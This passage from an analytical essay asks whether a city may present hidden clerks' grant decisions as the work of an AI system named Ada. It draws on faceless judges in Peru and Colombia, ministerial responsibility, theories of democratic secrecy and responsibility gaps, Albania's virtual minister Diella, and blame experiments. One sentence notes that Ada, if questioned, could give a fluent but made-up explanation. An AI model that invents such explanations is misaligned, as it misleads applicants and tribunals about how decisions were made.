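The city can also make bribery difficult without secrecy. Suppose 40 clerks share the work and a computer randomly assigns each file to two of them, who must agree. A briber would have to bribe 29 of the 40 to have an even chance of controlling both. Random assignment doesn't prevent revenge, though, since an angry applicant can still attack whoever signed the letter. To prevent that, the city has to conceal which clerk handled which file.

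The risk of gaming gives the city a reason to conceal only some of its methods. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) examines the American government's argument that it must protect its intelligence sources and methods. Chinen finds the argument compelling in some cases, but the need for secrecy varies with what outsiders already know about a method and how easily they could counter it. In the grant office, the €900 rule is easy to exploit, but a rule that favours households with children is hard to exploit if the city checks its population register. The city could publish the household rule and withhold the €900 rule, or replace the €900 rule with a random check of one claim in ten, which it could safely announce.

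People also have honest reasons to want to know how officials decide. *Secret Policies* (2019), a law review article about the US Department of Justice, mentions a confidential memorandum on lawsuits that private citizens bring over fraud against the government. The memorandum explains how officials should evaluate a recommendation that the government stay out of such a case. The article raises the question of whether people considering a lawsuit should be able to see the memorandum. Someone deciding whether to risk her job by reporting her employer would have good reason to read it. Similarly, a grant applicant who knows what the clerks look for can send the right payslip the first time.

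### The faceless judges of Colombia and Peru

In the 1990s, Colombia and Peru hid the identities of judges who tried some of their most dangerous defendants. Colombian drug traffickers had been murdering judges who handled their cases. In November 1985, guerrillas seized the Palace of Justice in Bogotá, and nearly half of the Supreme Court's justices died in the siege and the army's assault on the building. Colombia later sent drug and terrorism cases to special courts with anonymous judges. Peru introduced anonymous judges for terrorism cases in 1992, while it was fighting the Shining Path and the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement (MRTA).

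Faceless judges (*jueces sin rostro*) sat behind screens or one-way glass, often with equipment that distorted their voices. In Peru they did not sign their judgments, and official papers identified them by code numbers.

Jaime Castillo Petruzzi was one of four Chileans whom Peru accused of belonging to the MRTA and tried for treason in military courts. At his preliminary hearing, on a military base in November 1993, the judge, the clerk and the prosecutor were all faceless, and Castillo Petruzzi wore a blindfold and handcuffs. His lawyer could not speak to him privately beforehand, see the prosecution's evidence or cross-examine the witnesses quoted in the police report. On 6 January 1994 the lawyer had 40 minutes with the case file and then presented his defence. The judge sentenced Castillo Petruzzi to life imprisonment the next day.

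The defendants could not find out whether a judge was qualified or had a grudge against them, and therefore had no basis for challenging him. The law also barred these judges from recusing themselves, so even a judge who knew he was biased had to stay on the case.

In *Case of Castillo-Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (1999), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Peru had violated Article 8(1) of the American Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. Much of its reasoning concerned the use of military courts. The armed forces were both fighting the insurgents and judging them, and a minister appointed the senior military judges, who decided on their subordinates' promotions. The Court added that defendants who didn't know who their judge was could not assess his competence. It therefore condemned anonymity as part of a larger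 system and didn't decide whether anonymity alone would have violated Article 8(1).

Hiding a decision-maker's name from the public does not protect them from pressure inside the institution. In Peru, judges whose identities were hidden from defendants still depended on their superiors for promotion.

Another Peruvian case before the same Court shows that a code number is useless for accountability if nobody can or will match it to a person. In September 1999 the Court wanted to hear from a naval investigating judge known only as BT-10003000. Peru replied that it could not summon him because his name was unknown and the law made his identity secret.

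The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No. 32* (2007) interprets the right to a fair trial in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It criticises courts with anonymous, or "faceless", judges, even when an independent body has checked who the judges are. But it says that such courts *often* have other faults, such as secret hearings, threats to lawyers and too little time to prepare, and it concludes that a court operating in these circumstances fails the basic standards, whether or not its judges are faceless. That wording leaves some room for anonymity in an otherwise fair procedure. The Committee had been harsher in 1997, when it decided a complaint about the trial of Víctor Polay, an MRTA leader, and held that the faceless system itself did not guarantee that judges would be, and appear, independent and impartial.

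### What the anonymity achieved

The practice may have saved judges' lives, but a fall in attacks would not prove it, because both governments were also capturing or killing the leaders of the groups that threatened judges. Anonymity didn't protect everyone. In September 1992, gunmen in Medellín killed Myriam Rocío Vélez, one of Colombia's faceless judges, who had been working on a murder case against the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar.

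Many of Peru's quick convictions didn't last. Faceless military judges sentenced Abimael Guzmán, the leader of the Shining Path, to life imprisonment within weeks of his capture in 1992. Peru later had to try him again, and in 2006 a civilian court with named judges gave him the same sentence. Peru also pardoned about 500 people whom its courts had wrongly convicted of terrorism or treason. Hidden judges contributed to those mistakes, as did rushed trials and defence lawyers' inability to question the police. Peru stopped using faceless judges in 1997, and Colombia's special courts closed in 1999.

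A refused grant is much less serious than a life sentence, so the case against anonymity is weaker for grant clerks than for judges. But few clerks face the dangers of a judge in Medellín, so there is also less reason to hide them. Even in Colombia and Peru, where the danger was extreme, the governments concealed only who the judges were, and everyone knew that a human judge sat behind the glass.

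### Civil servants and the minister who answers for them

Many governments practise a milder form of anonymity. Under the British doctrine of ministerial responsibility, civil servants traditionally worked unnamed while their minister answered to Parliament for their work. In the *Carltona* case of 1943, a company objected that an official rather than the minister had decided to requisition its factory. The Court of Appeal held that the official's decision counted in law as the minister's own. The court reasoned that no minister could personally handle so many cases, and that the minister would have to answer to Parliament if an official did the work poorly.

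Defenders of anonymity for officials argue that it lets them give franker advice and serve the next government loyally, because the public doesn't associate them with the last one's policies. The public can still blame the minister. In 1954 Thomas Dugdale resigned as agriculture minister after an inquiry criticised how his officials had handled land at Crichel Down.

A minister has a reason to supervise his officials because members of Parliament can question him, send him back to his department to find out what happened, and help to remove him. Ada is a program with no career to lose, and the prospect of replacement doesn't make it watch the clerks more closely. This weakens any claim the city could make that its letters follow the same tradition, with Ada in the minister's place.

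When a clerk changes a result, Ada has no access to the clerk's reasons unless someone recorded them. The city might say that applicants can question Ada, since a modern chatbot can answer questions, but Ada could produce a fluent but made-up explanation, and the applicant would have no way to tell.

The British tradition has its own weaknesses. Ministers rarely resign over their officials' mistakes, and parliamentary committees now question senior officials directly, partly because a minister may know very little about a particular decision. But these are reasons to identify more of the people involved, so they don't support keeping everyone anonymous, as the city does.

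The comparison would work if a named official publicly answered for the decisions. Each letter could state that the director of grants is responsible for the decision, whether the model or a clerk made it. The clerks could then stay unnamed for the same reason that British civil servants did. The director would need the power to change the model's instructions, dismiss clerks and reverse decisions, or she would only be there to take the blame.

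### Thompson's test for a justified secret

Dennis Thompson's idea of second-order publicity is a general way to decide when a democratic government may keep a secret. *Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999) starts from the problem that some policies fail if officials disclose them for citizens to evaluate. An undercover police operation, for example, can't continue once the police announce where their officers are. Thompson's solution is for citizens to debate the secrecy itself, which requires them to know that officials are withholding something and why, but not what it is.

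Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, quotes an earlier version of the test by Thompson and the political theorist Amy Gutmann. It has three parts:

1. Officials may keep the details of a policy secret, but not the policy itself.
2. Officials may not conceal the fact that the details are secret.
3. Citizens can decide beforehand whether the policy is justified, and can review its details after officials have carried it out.

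Sagar's example is secret prisons. A government that wanted them would have to ask its citizens to approve the general policy of having them, but would not have to discuss any particular prison.

The test is stricter than Kant's, because a policy that could survive publicity in theory also has to go through an actual public decision. It also rules out deep secrets, since citizens can't debate a secret they don't know exists.

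Sagar doubts that the test restrains governments much. Explaining why something must be secret can itself reveal something, and because the executive judges how much it can safely explain, it can give very general reasons or none. For decades, American officials refused to publish even the total budget of the intelligence agencies. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, told Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about why it had risen or fallen, which would soon lead to details of the agencies' activities.

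This objection is much weaker for a grant office. Sagar limits his argument to secrecy that protects intelligence, and an enemy gains nothing useful from learning that a city employs caseworkers. But the head of the office could exaggerate the danger to her staff, so the council should ask someone else, such as the police or the city auditor, to assess it.

Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, raises a deeper objection. She argues that necessity can never give a government the authority to override democratic principles, even if citizens have debated the matter, because authority depends on rules and nobody can write a rule for genuine exceptions in advance. If people are later glad that officials kept a secret, she would call the secrecy "vindicated", which falls short of legitimate. She also warns that exceptions spread. The British government used a veto meant for exceptional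 cases to block the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The Information Commissioner, who oversees the country's freedom-of-information law, replied that the most significant Cabinet discussions would always count as exceptional.

Mokrosinska's argument about rules works best for emergencies that nobody foresaw, but a council can foresee angry grant applicants and write a rule about them. She also allows that some secrecy may be legitimate on grounds other than necessity. Her warning about exceptions still applies, because once the clerks are anonymous, their supervisors and the director may ask for the same protection. The council can guard against this by listing the jobs that qualify and giving the rule an expiry date.

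### What the test permits in the grant office

Under Thompson's test, the grant office would have to tell residents that staff can change Ada's decisions, so it would no longer be running an AI front. It could withhold the clerks' names if the council had openly debated the danger and voted for anonymity. After a year or two, the council would review how many threats and attempted bribes there had been, how many results the clerks had changed, and whether anonymity was still necessary. Fear of bribes and threats therefore justifies at most hiding the clerks' names, not claiming that an AI decides everything.

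A court or the city auditor would hold a register of names and be able to match every changed result to the clerk who changed it. The auditor should have direct access to staff records and the system's logs. If the office only sent her a list, it could leave someone out, and after a few years the city might have its own BT-10003000.

Each clerk could also have a permanent number that appears on the letters, much as police officers wear badge numbers. Suppose five clerks make 300 changes each in a year. If clerk 4 turned 120 grants into refusals while the others averaged 40, a journalist could notice this in the published figures and ask the auditor to investigate. She might have an innocent explanation, such as specialising in forged documents, and the auditor could check it without naming her.

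The hardest problem for the defendants in Peru was challenging a judge they couldn't identify. The grant office could partly solve this by letting an applicant list people who should not handle her file, such as her former husband's relatives. The auditor would compare the list with the register and reassign the file if necessary, without telling the applicant whether anyone matched. This wouldn't help with conflicts she didn't know about, so the clerks would also have to declare any conflicts of interest and withdraw from those files.

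Anonymity should end when an applicant appeals. The UN Human Rights Committee says the right to a fair hearing covers decisions about social security benefits, but only those to which the law gives an entitlement. Where the right applies, an independent tribunal must decide the matter at one stage at least. A hardship grant would probably qualify if the city's rules entitle everyone who meets the criteria to one. An unnamed clerk could then make the initial decision, provided a tribunal with named members heard the appeal. Those members might also face threats. The Committee says states must protect judges against intimidation, which a city can usually do by securing the building and prosecuting people who make threats.

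## Accountability and the case of Albania's virtual minister

An applicant who takes the grant office to a tribunal needs to question someone who can explain the decision. If a clerk refused her application but the city sends a technician to explain how Ada works, the tribunal can't learn why the clerk refused it.

### The four parts of accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. One can therefore check whether a public body is accountable by asking who answers to whom, for what, and with what consequences.

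| Question | If the city names the clerk who refused the grant | If the letter says that Ada refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | The clerk, or the director who supervises her | Nobody the applicant knows of |
| To whom? | The tribunal, the council and the auditor | The same bodies |
| For what? | The clerk's judgment of the file | A supposed error in the software |
| With what consequences? | A new decision, and a warning or dismissal if the clerk acted badly | A new decision, and perhaps an update to the software |

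With Ada's name on it, the letter no longer names the person who should answer for the refusal. The tribunal can still overturn the refusal, but its members are likely to ask about the software. They may tell the city to improve the model, and the clerk can make the same mistake the following week.

The city could point out that an applicant who wins her appeal gets her money whoever was at fault, but this helps only the people who appeal. Suppose a clerk wrongly refuses 90 applicants in a year and nine of them appeal and win. A tribunal that knew the same clerk had handled all nine files could ask the auditor to check the rest of her work. If it thought the refusals were nine unrelated software errors, it would have no reason to ask, and the other 81 applicants would get nothing.

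Clerks are still partly accountable to the head of the office, who can read the log of changed results, ask a clerk to explain a change and dismiss the clerk if the explanation is bad. But a dismissed clerk might sue, and the lawsuit would reveal that clerks change Ada's decisions. The head therefore has a reason to overlook misconduct that she would punish in an ordinary office, and no outsider knows enough to question her about it.

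### Responsibility gaps and hidden people

Sometimes nobody answers for a harm because nobody deserves the blame. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap. The idea relies on the common view that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control.

To an applicant, such a gap looks like a cover-up, since in both cases something went wrong and no one accepts responsibility. One way to tell them apart is to imagine an investigator who can read every log, email and contract in the office. If a clerk secretly refused the grant, she would find the clerk, but in a real responsibility gap she would find only people who took reasonable care.

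Suppose Ada has learned from old files that applicants who pay their rent in cash rarely qualify. A local bank then fails, hundreds of tenants start paying in cash, and Ada wrongly refuses 60 of them. The city tested the model thoroughly, checked its results every month and switched it off as soon as the errors appeared. The city may owe the 60 tenants compensation, but it is hard to identify anyone who did something wrong.

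More often, the investigator would find several people who each contributed a little. Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. The head of the office wrote the sentence about households with children, the supplier chose a threshold, and the council cut the budget. Each can blame the others, but the investigator can question all of them.

A responsibility gap and concealed human control need different solutions. A city can deal with a responsibility gap by deciding in advance who will pay for unforeseeable errors and who will repair the system. If a clerk is secretly changing results, a compensation fund would let her continue while the public paid for the harm. The city has to find her, but searching for a culprit doesn't help with a responsibility gap, because there isn't one.

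Critics of Matthias doubt that real responsibility gaps are common, because someone chose to use a machine whose behaviour they couldn't predict. That's a fair point, but it doesn't settle how much blame that person deserves if they had good reasons and took precautions. In any case, an office can't credibly claim that nobody was responsible for a decision while it hides people who may have made it.

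Danaher describes a further difficulty, which he calls a retribution gap. Many people who are harmed want to punish someone who deserves it, but a robot isn't a suitable target. He warns that they may punish a scapegoat instead.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person who often becomes that scapegoat a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash, absorbing the force of the impact to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for what it does, even though she had little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it.

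One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The confused pilots let the plane stall, and all 228 people on board died. Many accounts stressed the pilots' errors, but they suddenly had to fly manually, which they had little practice doing because automation had taken over so much of their routine flying.

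The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car shows how blame can be divided. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, so the case is less clear than Elish's definition suggests, but she had not designed the job, which consisted of watching a machine do almost everything correctly.

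People blame Ada for the decisions of the hidden clerks in the grant office, so the clerks are not a moral crumple zone as long as they stay hidden. They could quickly become one if a newspaper discovered that staff change results. The head of the office could then accuse a junior clerk of having "interfered with the system" and dismiss her. The public could not tell that she had followed instructions, because the city had never published any.

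### Green's objection to human oversight

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring human oversight. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some prohibit decisions without human involvement, some emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful".

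Green objects that people are bad at the supervision these policies require. Research on automation finds that they often follow incorrect advice and often depart from correct advice. Relying on their supervision therefore makes a flawed algorithm look safer than it is. It also protects the agency that chose the algorithm and the company that sold it, because each can say that a human made the final decision.

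The grant office could easily produce this result. Suppose the city cuts the time for each file from 20 minutes to five and has one half-time clerk approve every result. If Ada is right 92 percent of the time, about one file in every 12 or 13 will contain an error, and the clerk would have to concentrate all day to catch them. She'll probably miss many. When one comes to light, the letter will have her signature on it, and the manager who cut the review time won't have signed anything.

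Green would require an agency to show why an algorithm is appropriate for a decision at all, and to provide evidence that people can supervise it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

His argument leaves room for useful human review, since experienced clerks who choose which files to examine may still improve the results. But it does imply that the grant office couldn't restore accountability just by announcing that humans check Ada's work. The office would then be using the reviewers to hide Ada's faults, and whoever bought and configured Ada would still escape questions, just as when the office used Ada to hide people's involvement.

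### Ethics sinks

Organisations can also avoid blame without a scapegoat. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which a decision follows from a rule or process and complaints never reach anyone who can change it. A familiar example is a gate agent who can't rebook a passenger because "the system won't let me", so the passenger's anger goes no further than someone who has no power to help.

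A similar phrase, "ethics sink", appears in a 2025 argument against treating AI systems as moral agents. If people regard an AI as the one who acted wrongly, they direct their criticism at something that can't make amends, lose its job or feel ashamed. The criticism has no effect, and the people who built and deployed the system don't have to respond to it. An organisation could even arrange this on purpose, by advertising its software as having a conscience and then blaming the software when something goes wrong.

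Someone could consistently hold that an AI is a moral agent and that its developers are fully responsible for what it does, just as one bank robber's guilt doesn't reduce an accomplice's. The danger therefore depends on how people actually assign blame, which is a question for experiments, and on institutions. A tribunal has limited time, so the hours it spends on whether Ada "meant" to discriminate leave fewer for questioning the director of grants.

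In September 2025 Albania gave a computer program the title of minister. A parliament can question and remove a minister, so the title implies that its holder can answer for their actions.

### How Diella became a virtual minister

Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the website through which Albanians apply for official documents and services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) runs the site and built the assistant. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* reproduces the government's description of Diella, which gives its "birth" as 19 January 2025. By that September, it had recorded 972,000 interactions with users, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal.

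The virtual minister's name comes from the Albanian word for sun, and it appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. The face is that of Anila Bisha, a well-known actress whose contract for the use of her image was due to expire in December 2025, according to Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*.

Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, promoted the assistant just after winning a fourth term. On 12 September 2025 President Bajram Begaj signed decree number 331, which appointed Rama. Its second article made him responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of a virtual minister of artificial intelligence, Diella. Decree number 333, which appointed the rest of the cabinet on 15 September, repeated the arrangement. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reported that the virtual minister would oversee public procurement,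 the process by which the state buys goods and services from companies.

The opposition Democratic Party immediately called this unconstitutional. The president's office replied that the president had appointed only a prime minister, who met all the constitutional requirements, and had given him one specific extra function at the winning party's proposal (reported in Lajmifundit's *Krijimi i ministres “robot” Diella, Presidenca sqaron vendimin e Begajt*). On paper, then, the decrees named a human being who was responsible for the AI, which the grant office has never done.

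The decrees were less clear about what Rama was responsible for. The phrase "establishment and functioning" might cover only whether the system runs, or it might also cover whether a particular company should have won a contract.

Parliament met on 18 September to consider the new government's programme. *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* recounts that Rama gave Diella part of his speaking time, saying the decree had made Diella one of his responsibilities. The avatar then appeared on the chamber's screens and began, "Some have called me 'unconstitutional' because I am not a human being." The speech went on to claim that this had hurt Diella. The German broadcaster DW reported that the session broke down within minutes amid shouting, banging on desks and walkouts.

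Channels TV, a Nigerian broadcaster, noted that it was unclear how the video had been made or where the speech came from. Rama's staff might have written every word, or a language model might have produced a draft that someone approved, and nobody in the chamber could tell which. If staff did write it, they attributed a political argument about the constitution, and hurt feelings, to a program that has neither opinions nor feelings. The opposition could not question the video. It could question Rama, who had given the video his speaking time, but he could attribute the speech to Diella.

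In October 2025 Rama told an audience in Berlin that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for the 83 members of parliament from his Socialist Party. The joke was harmless, but it left out who would build, pay for or supervise the software.

### What Rama promised about tenders

Corruption in public contracts is a long-standing problem in Albania, which hopes to join the European Union, and Rama presented Diella as a solution. He said the AI would make all decisions on tenders (in which companies bid for a public contract), making them "100 per cent corruption-free", Channels TV reported. He also promised that all public money spent through tenders would be perfectly transparent.

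Rama has also said that the government does not delegate final decisions to Diella. This is more reassuring legally, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise, because a company can still bribe the person who makes the final decision. The AI might make bribery riskier, for example by recording a score that the official would have to justify overriding. That would be useful, but it would fall well short of the promised 100 percent.

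Even an AI that made every final decision couldn't guarantee tenders free of corruption, because much of a tender is settled before anyone compares the bids. Suppose two firms compete to repair a road, and the system gives each a score out of 100 for price and another for experience.

| | Price | Experience | Total if price counts for 60% | Total if price counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90 | 60 | 78 | 72 |
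| Firm B | 60 | 90 | 72 | 78 |

Even if nobody can bribe the AI that scores bids, an official can still steer a contract to a company she favors. She can make experience count for more than price if that favors the company, and the AI will then choose it while scoring every bid correctly. She can also write a specification that only that company can meet, set a deadline that only it knew about in advance, or agree to pay it more after it has won.

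There is little sign that Diella has decided any tenders. Reporting in 2026 described its procurement role as still in development. Rama had promised results from a system that his government had not finished building, so nobody could check his promise against actual results.

### The arrests at AKSHI

In December 2025 the Albanian authorities placed the leaders of AKSHI, the agency that had built Diella, under house arrest. The arrests were part of an investigation into alleged tender rigging, the kind of corruption that Diella was supposed to end.

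The accused have not been convicted, and the allegations may be false. No available evidence shows that anyone used Diella in the alleged rigging or that hidden staff have been deciding tenders in its name. A story about Diella taking a bribe, which spread in December 2025, was satire.

The arrests are still relevant to Rama's promise because they were a reminder that people run the government agency that builds and maintains Diella. Someone at such an agency who wanted to favour a company could change the system's data, instructions or scoring weights. This is not a claim that anyone at AKSHI did so. But whether an AI handles tenders fairly depends on the honesty of whoever can alter it, or on someone else being able to catch them.

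Bisha took legal action over the use of her face and voice. The public sees her likeness whenever it sees the virtual minister, but she has no influence over what the system does. A businessman angry about a lost contract would see the face of someone who had no part in the decision.

The government gave Diella, a program, the title, face and voice of someone who makes decisions, and told the public very little about the people behind it. DW reported in October 2025 that the government had given no details of the system's data or code, or of how humans would oversee it. This evidence does not justify calling Diella an AI front, because an AI front needs people who secretly make or steer the decisions, and the decrees name Rama as the person responsible.

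### The Constitutional Court's decision

Thirty-nine Democratic Party lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the two decrees that concerned Diella. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure, had given the prime minister responsibilities found in neither the constitution nor any law, and had broken the rules for appointing ministers. Their leader in parliament, Gazment Bardhi, dismissed Diella as propaganda, according to Startmag's *Why Diella the virtual minister of Albania created with AI ended up*.

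The court held a hearing in May 2026, rejected the request by a majority on 8 October and published its reasons on 9 November. The judges considered three ways the case might have come before them and found that none was available, so they did not decide whether the arrangement was constitutional. The court wrote that "there is no place for examining the merits of the applicants' claims" (quoted in Albanian in 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*, 2026).

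| What the court might have reviewed | Why it refused |
|---|---|
| A general rule that conflicts with the constitution | The decrees address one person, the prime minister, and set no general rules |
| A dispute over powers between state bodies | The lawmakers identified no power of their own that anyone had infringed |
| The eligibility of someone who holds a constitutional office | The decrees did not appoint Diella to any such office |

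The court explained that Diella held no office because it is "an artificial intelligence program" that does not represent a real person with legal capacity and cannot act independently. The rules on who may become a minister, and on which other jobs a minister may hold, therefore don't apply to it. The court also said there was no ministry, since Diella has no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports this reasoning, relying on the state news agency ATSH.

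Awkwardly, this reasoning makes it harder to challenge the title of minister in this way when it goes to something that can't hold office at all than when it goes to an ineligible person. The court could have examined the president's appointment of an ineligible person, but here there was no appointment to examine.

The court also considered AI in public administration more generally. It held that powers come from the constitution and the law, and belong to the bodies or officials to whom the law assigns them. It said that "the use of a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace this competence." Whoever has the power remains responsible for anything done through an AI system and, as Radio Nacional (2026) paraphrases the court, cannot use the technology as an excuse to avoid responsibility.

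The judges also required public bodies to have a clear and predictable legal basis for using AI, especially when its results may affect people's rights. Those bodies must ensure human and institutional oversight, protect personal data, guard against cyberattacks and prevent discrimination and algorithmic bias. It must also be possible to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. Green would probably ask a ministry for evidence that its overseers can do their job, but the reports of the decision mention no such requirement.

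It is unclear how much these conditions will change. The decrees stayed in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026), and the reports mention no order or deadline for the government. But an official who denied responsibility for a contract by claiming that Diella had awarded it would now be contradicting the Constitutional Court.

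Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented, saying the court should have examined the merits and struck down the provisions. They argued that a minister has to be a natural person because the job includes bearing political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also rejected the view that calling Diella a minister was merely a political choice or a matter of image, because they found that the title conflicts with the laws on how the state administration and the Council of Ministers are organised.

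Neither the majority nor the dissenters thought that software can be a minister, but they disagreed about whether presenting it as one has legal significance. The majority looked at what the decrees did and found that they had created no new office. The dissenters also considered what the public had been told. The dissenters' approach fits better with the concern about accountability, because a person who believes that a minister made a decision will direct her complaint to that minister, whatever the decrees' legal effect.

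Another judge agreed that the request should fail but thought the majority should have stopped after finding that the decrees set no general rules. He thought that by also ruling on disputes over powers and on eligibility, which the lawmakers had not raised in that form, the court might make it harder for others to raise those questions later, because courts usually refuse to decide the same matter twice.

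### The government's case

The government can claim that the decision supports its long-standing position. The president's office had insisted from the beginning that he appointed a human prime minister and no one else. The court likewise found that Diella is a tool for processing procurement data faster and more efficiently, meant to prevent illegal conduct. If the law already makes a human responsible for every tender, Diella's title of minister doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility.

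The government also has a reasonable motive. Its website describes Diella as a bold step towards making advanced technology part of public institutions, improving access to services and digitising state documents and procedures. Albanians have good reason to distrust officials who award contracts, and a system that compared every bid in the same way and kept a record could help even if its inventors oversold it. An announcement about procurement software would have attracted almost no attention. By calling the software a minister, Rama put corruption in tenders on front pages around the world and made failure embarrassing for his government.

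A defender could add that nobody was really fooled, because adults know that an animated minister doesn't sit in cabinet meetings, just as they know that a bank's mascot doesn't approve their mortgage.

This last argument is only partly convincing. People may know that Diella isn't a person and still believe that it will decide tenders, since the prime minister told them so. The website's figures show that people used an online assistant nearly a million times, which is some evidence that it was useful for obtaining certificates, but not that it can judge bids for a motorway.

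Critics took a less favorable view of the same publicity. *Albania’s AI Minister dilemma* (2025), an opinion piece in European Western Balkans, calls the launch a carefully staged spectacle and an extension of Rama's authoritarian style of leadership. That judgment concerns his motives, which are hard to prove. An expert named Semanaj made a more practical criticism, telling DW that a country that builds AI systems must also build institutions to monitor and control them.

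### What a losing bidder could not find out

Suppose Diella's procurement role eventually begins, and a construction company loses a contract to repair a bridge but thinks its bid was the best. After the court's decision, the company knows that Diella is not legally responsible for the award. The public body or official whom the law empowers to award the contract is responsible, and can't avoid that responsibility by blaming Diella.

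This is a real gain for the company. Albanian law already lets an unsuccessful bidder complain to a Public Procurement Commission, and the company can now rebut any claim that the computer decided. Of the four questions, the court has settled who answers in principle.

It may still be hard to identify that person in practice, because at least three parties could have caused a bad result. The body that needed the bridge wrote the specification and signed the contract. AKSHI built the software. The decrees make Rama responsible for Diella's "functioning". If a programming error gave the company's bid a low score, the contracting body could say that it had relied on AKSHI, and AKSHI could say that it had only supplied a tool. The court's principle points to the contracting body, but that body may be unable to explain the score, and the reports of the decision don't cover what AKSHI and Rama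 would be responsible for.

The company would also lack most of the facts it needs for a complaint. It couldn't tell from the decision whether Diella had scored its bid or only summarised it for an official. If there was a score, the company wouldn't know who had chosen the weights for price and experience, or whether the weights had changed after the bids arrived. It also wouldn't know whether an official had overruled the system in favour of the winner, who at AKSHI could alter the system's instructions, or whether anyone had done so that month.

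Other Albanian rules may not fill these gaps. *AI and Human Rights* (December 2025), a policy paper by the Albanian Helsinki Committee and the research centre SCIDEV, found that the existing instruments offer technical guidance on AI but no clear legal obligations. They establish no mechanisms for oversight, accountability or assessing the effects on human rights, and the government's methodology for AI is only advisory. A national AI strategy was still awaiting approval when the paper was published, so the rules may have improved since.

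The company might lose its complaint even if it knew all the facts, because the other bid was better. But if the commission can't find out whether a person intervened, it has to take the government's word that nobody changed the machine's result. An honest official who had never touched the score would also have no record to prove it.

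## What experiments show about blame and trust

Albania's Constitutional Court held that officials remain responsible for what they do through an AI system, but the public may still blame them less when something goes wrong. After Air Berlin went bankrupt in 2017, ticket prices in Germany jumped, and the rival airline Lufthansa blamed an automated booking system. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's cartel office, replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms." Several research teams have since tested whether organisations and officials receive less blame when they use an algorithm, and their results conflict.

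### Evidence that an AI takes some of the blame

*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes a test of Mundt's claim with 149 people at a German university. Participants solved ten logic puzzles. Each then chose whether another participant's bonus would depend on the chooser's own answers or on an agent's. For 76 people the agent was a fellow participant, and for 73 it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, and decided in advance what to do after each possible result.

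In the algorithm group, people gave a chooser 85 cents on average when her own answers failed, and €1.30 when she had delegated and the algorithm failed. In the group with human agents, the corresponding amounts were 73 and 83 cents. The difference was statistically significant in the algorithm group (p = 0.041) but not in the human-agent group (p = 0.559), so the paper concludes that people can shift blame to a machine but not to another person.

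That conclusion is too strong. One gap can be statistically significant and another not, even if the two hardly differ, so the gaps should be compared directly. For a chooser who failed, delegating to the algorithm was worth about 35 cents more than delegating to a person. The published p-values imply that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The choosers didn't seem to expect any protection either. Although 56 percent delegated to the algorithm and 46 percent to a person, that difference could also easily be due to chance.

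The better evidence for shielding comes from China. In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) gave 1,098 Chinese citizens short invented stories about administrative errors. People blamed the authorities less for errors made by an AI, or by officials with an AI's help, than for errors by human decision-makers. They blamed the authorities more when they also learned how deserving the victims were. The grant office's situation is similar, since it also involves an administrative error and public blame of the government. If the result holds elsewhere, the city could reduce blame for a wrongful refusal by putting Ada's name on it, though blame could rise again if the public learned how deserving the applicant was.

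### Evidence that officials keep the blame

Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, found no such benefit in the Netherlands. They preregistered their experiment, filing their plan before collecting the data. Their 2,483 participants held public organisations just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by humans. But they assigned more responsibility when the organisation had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside supplier had. These results suggest that a city would avoid little blame by automating its decisions, though buying the software from a supplier might reduce the blame somewhat.

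Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decides alone. In others an algorithm, a probation officer or both recommend probation or prison, and the judge follows or rejects the advice.

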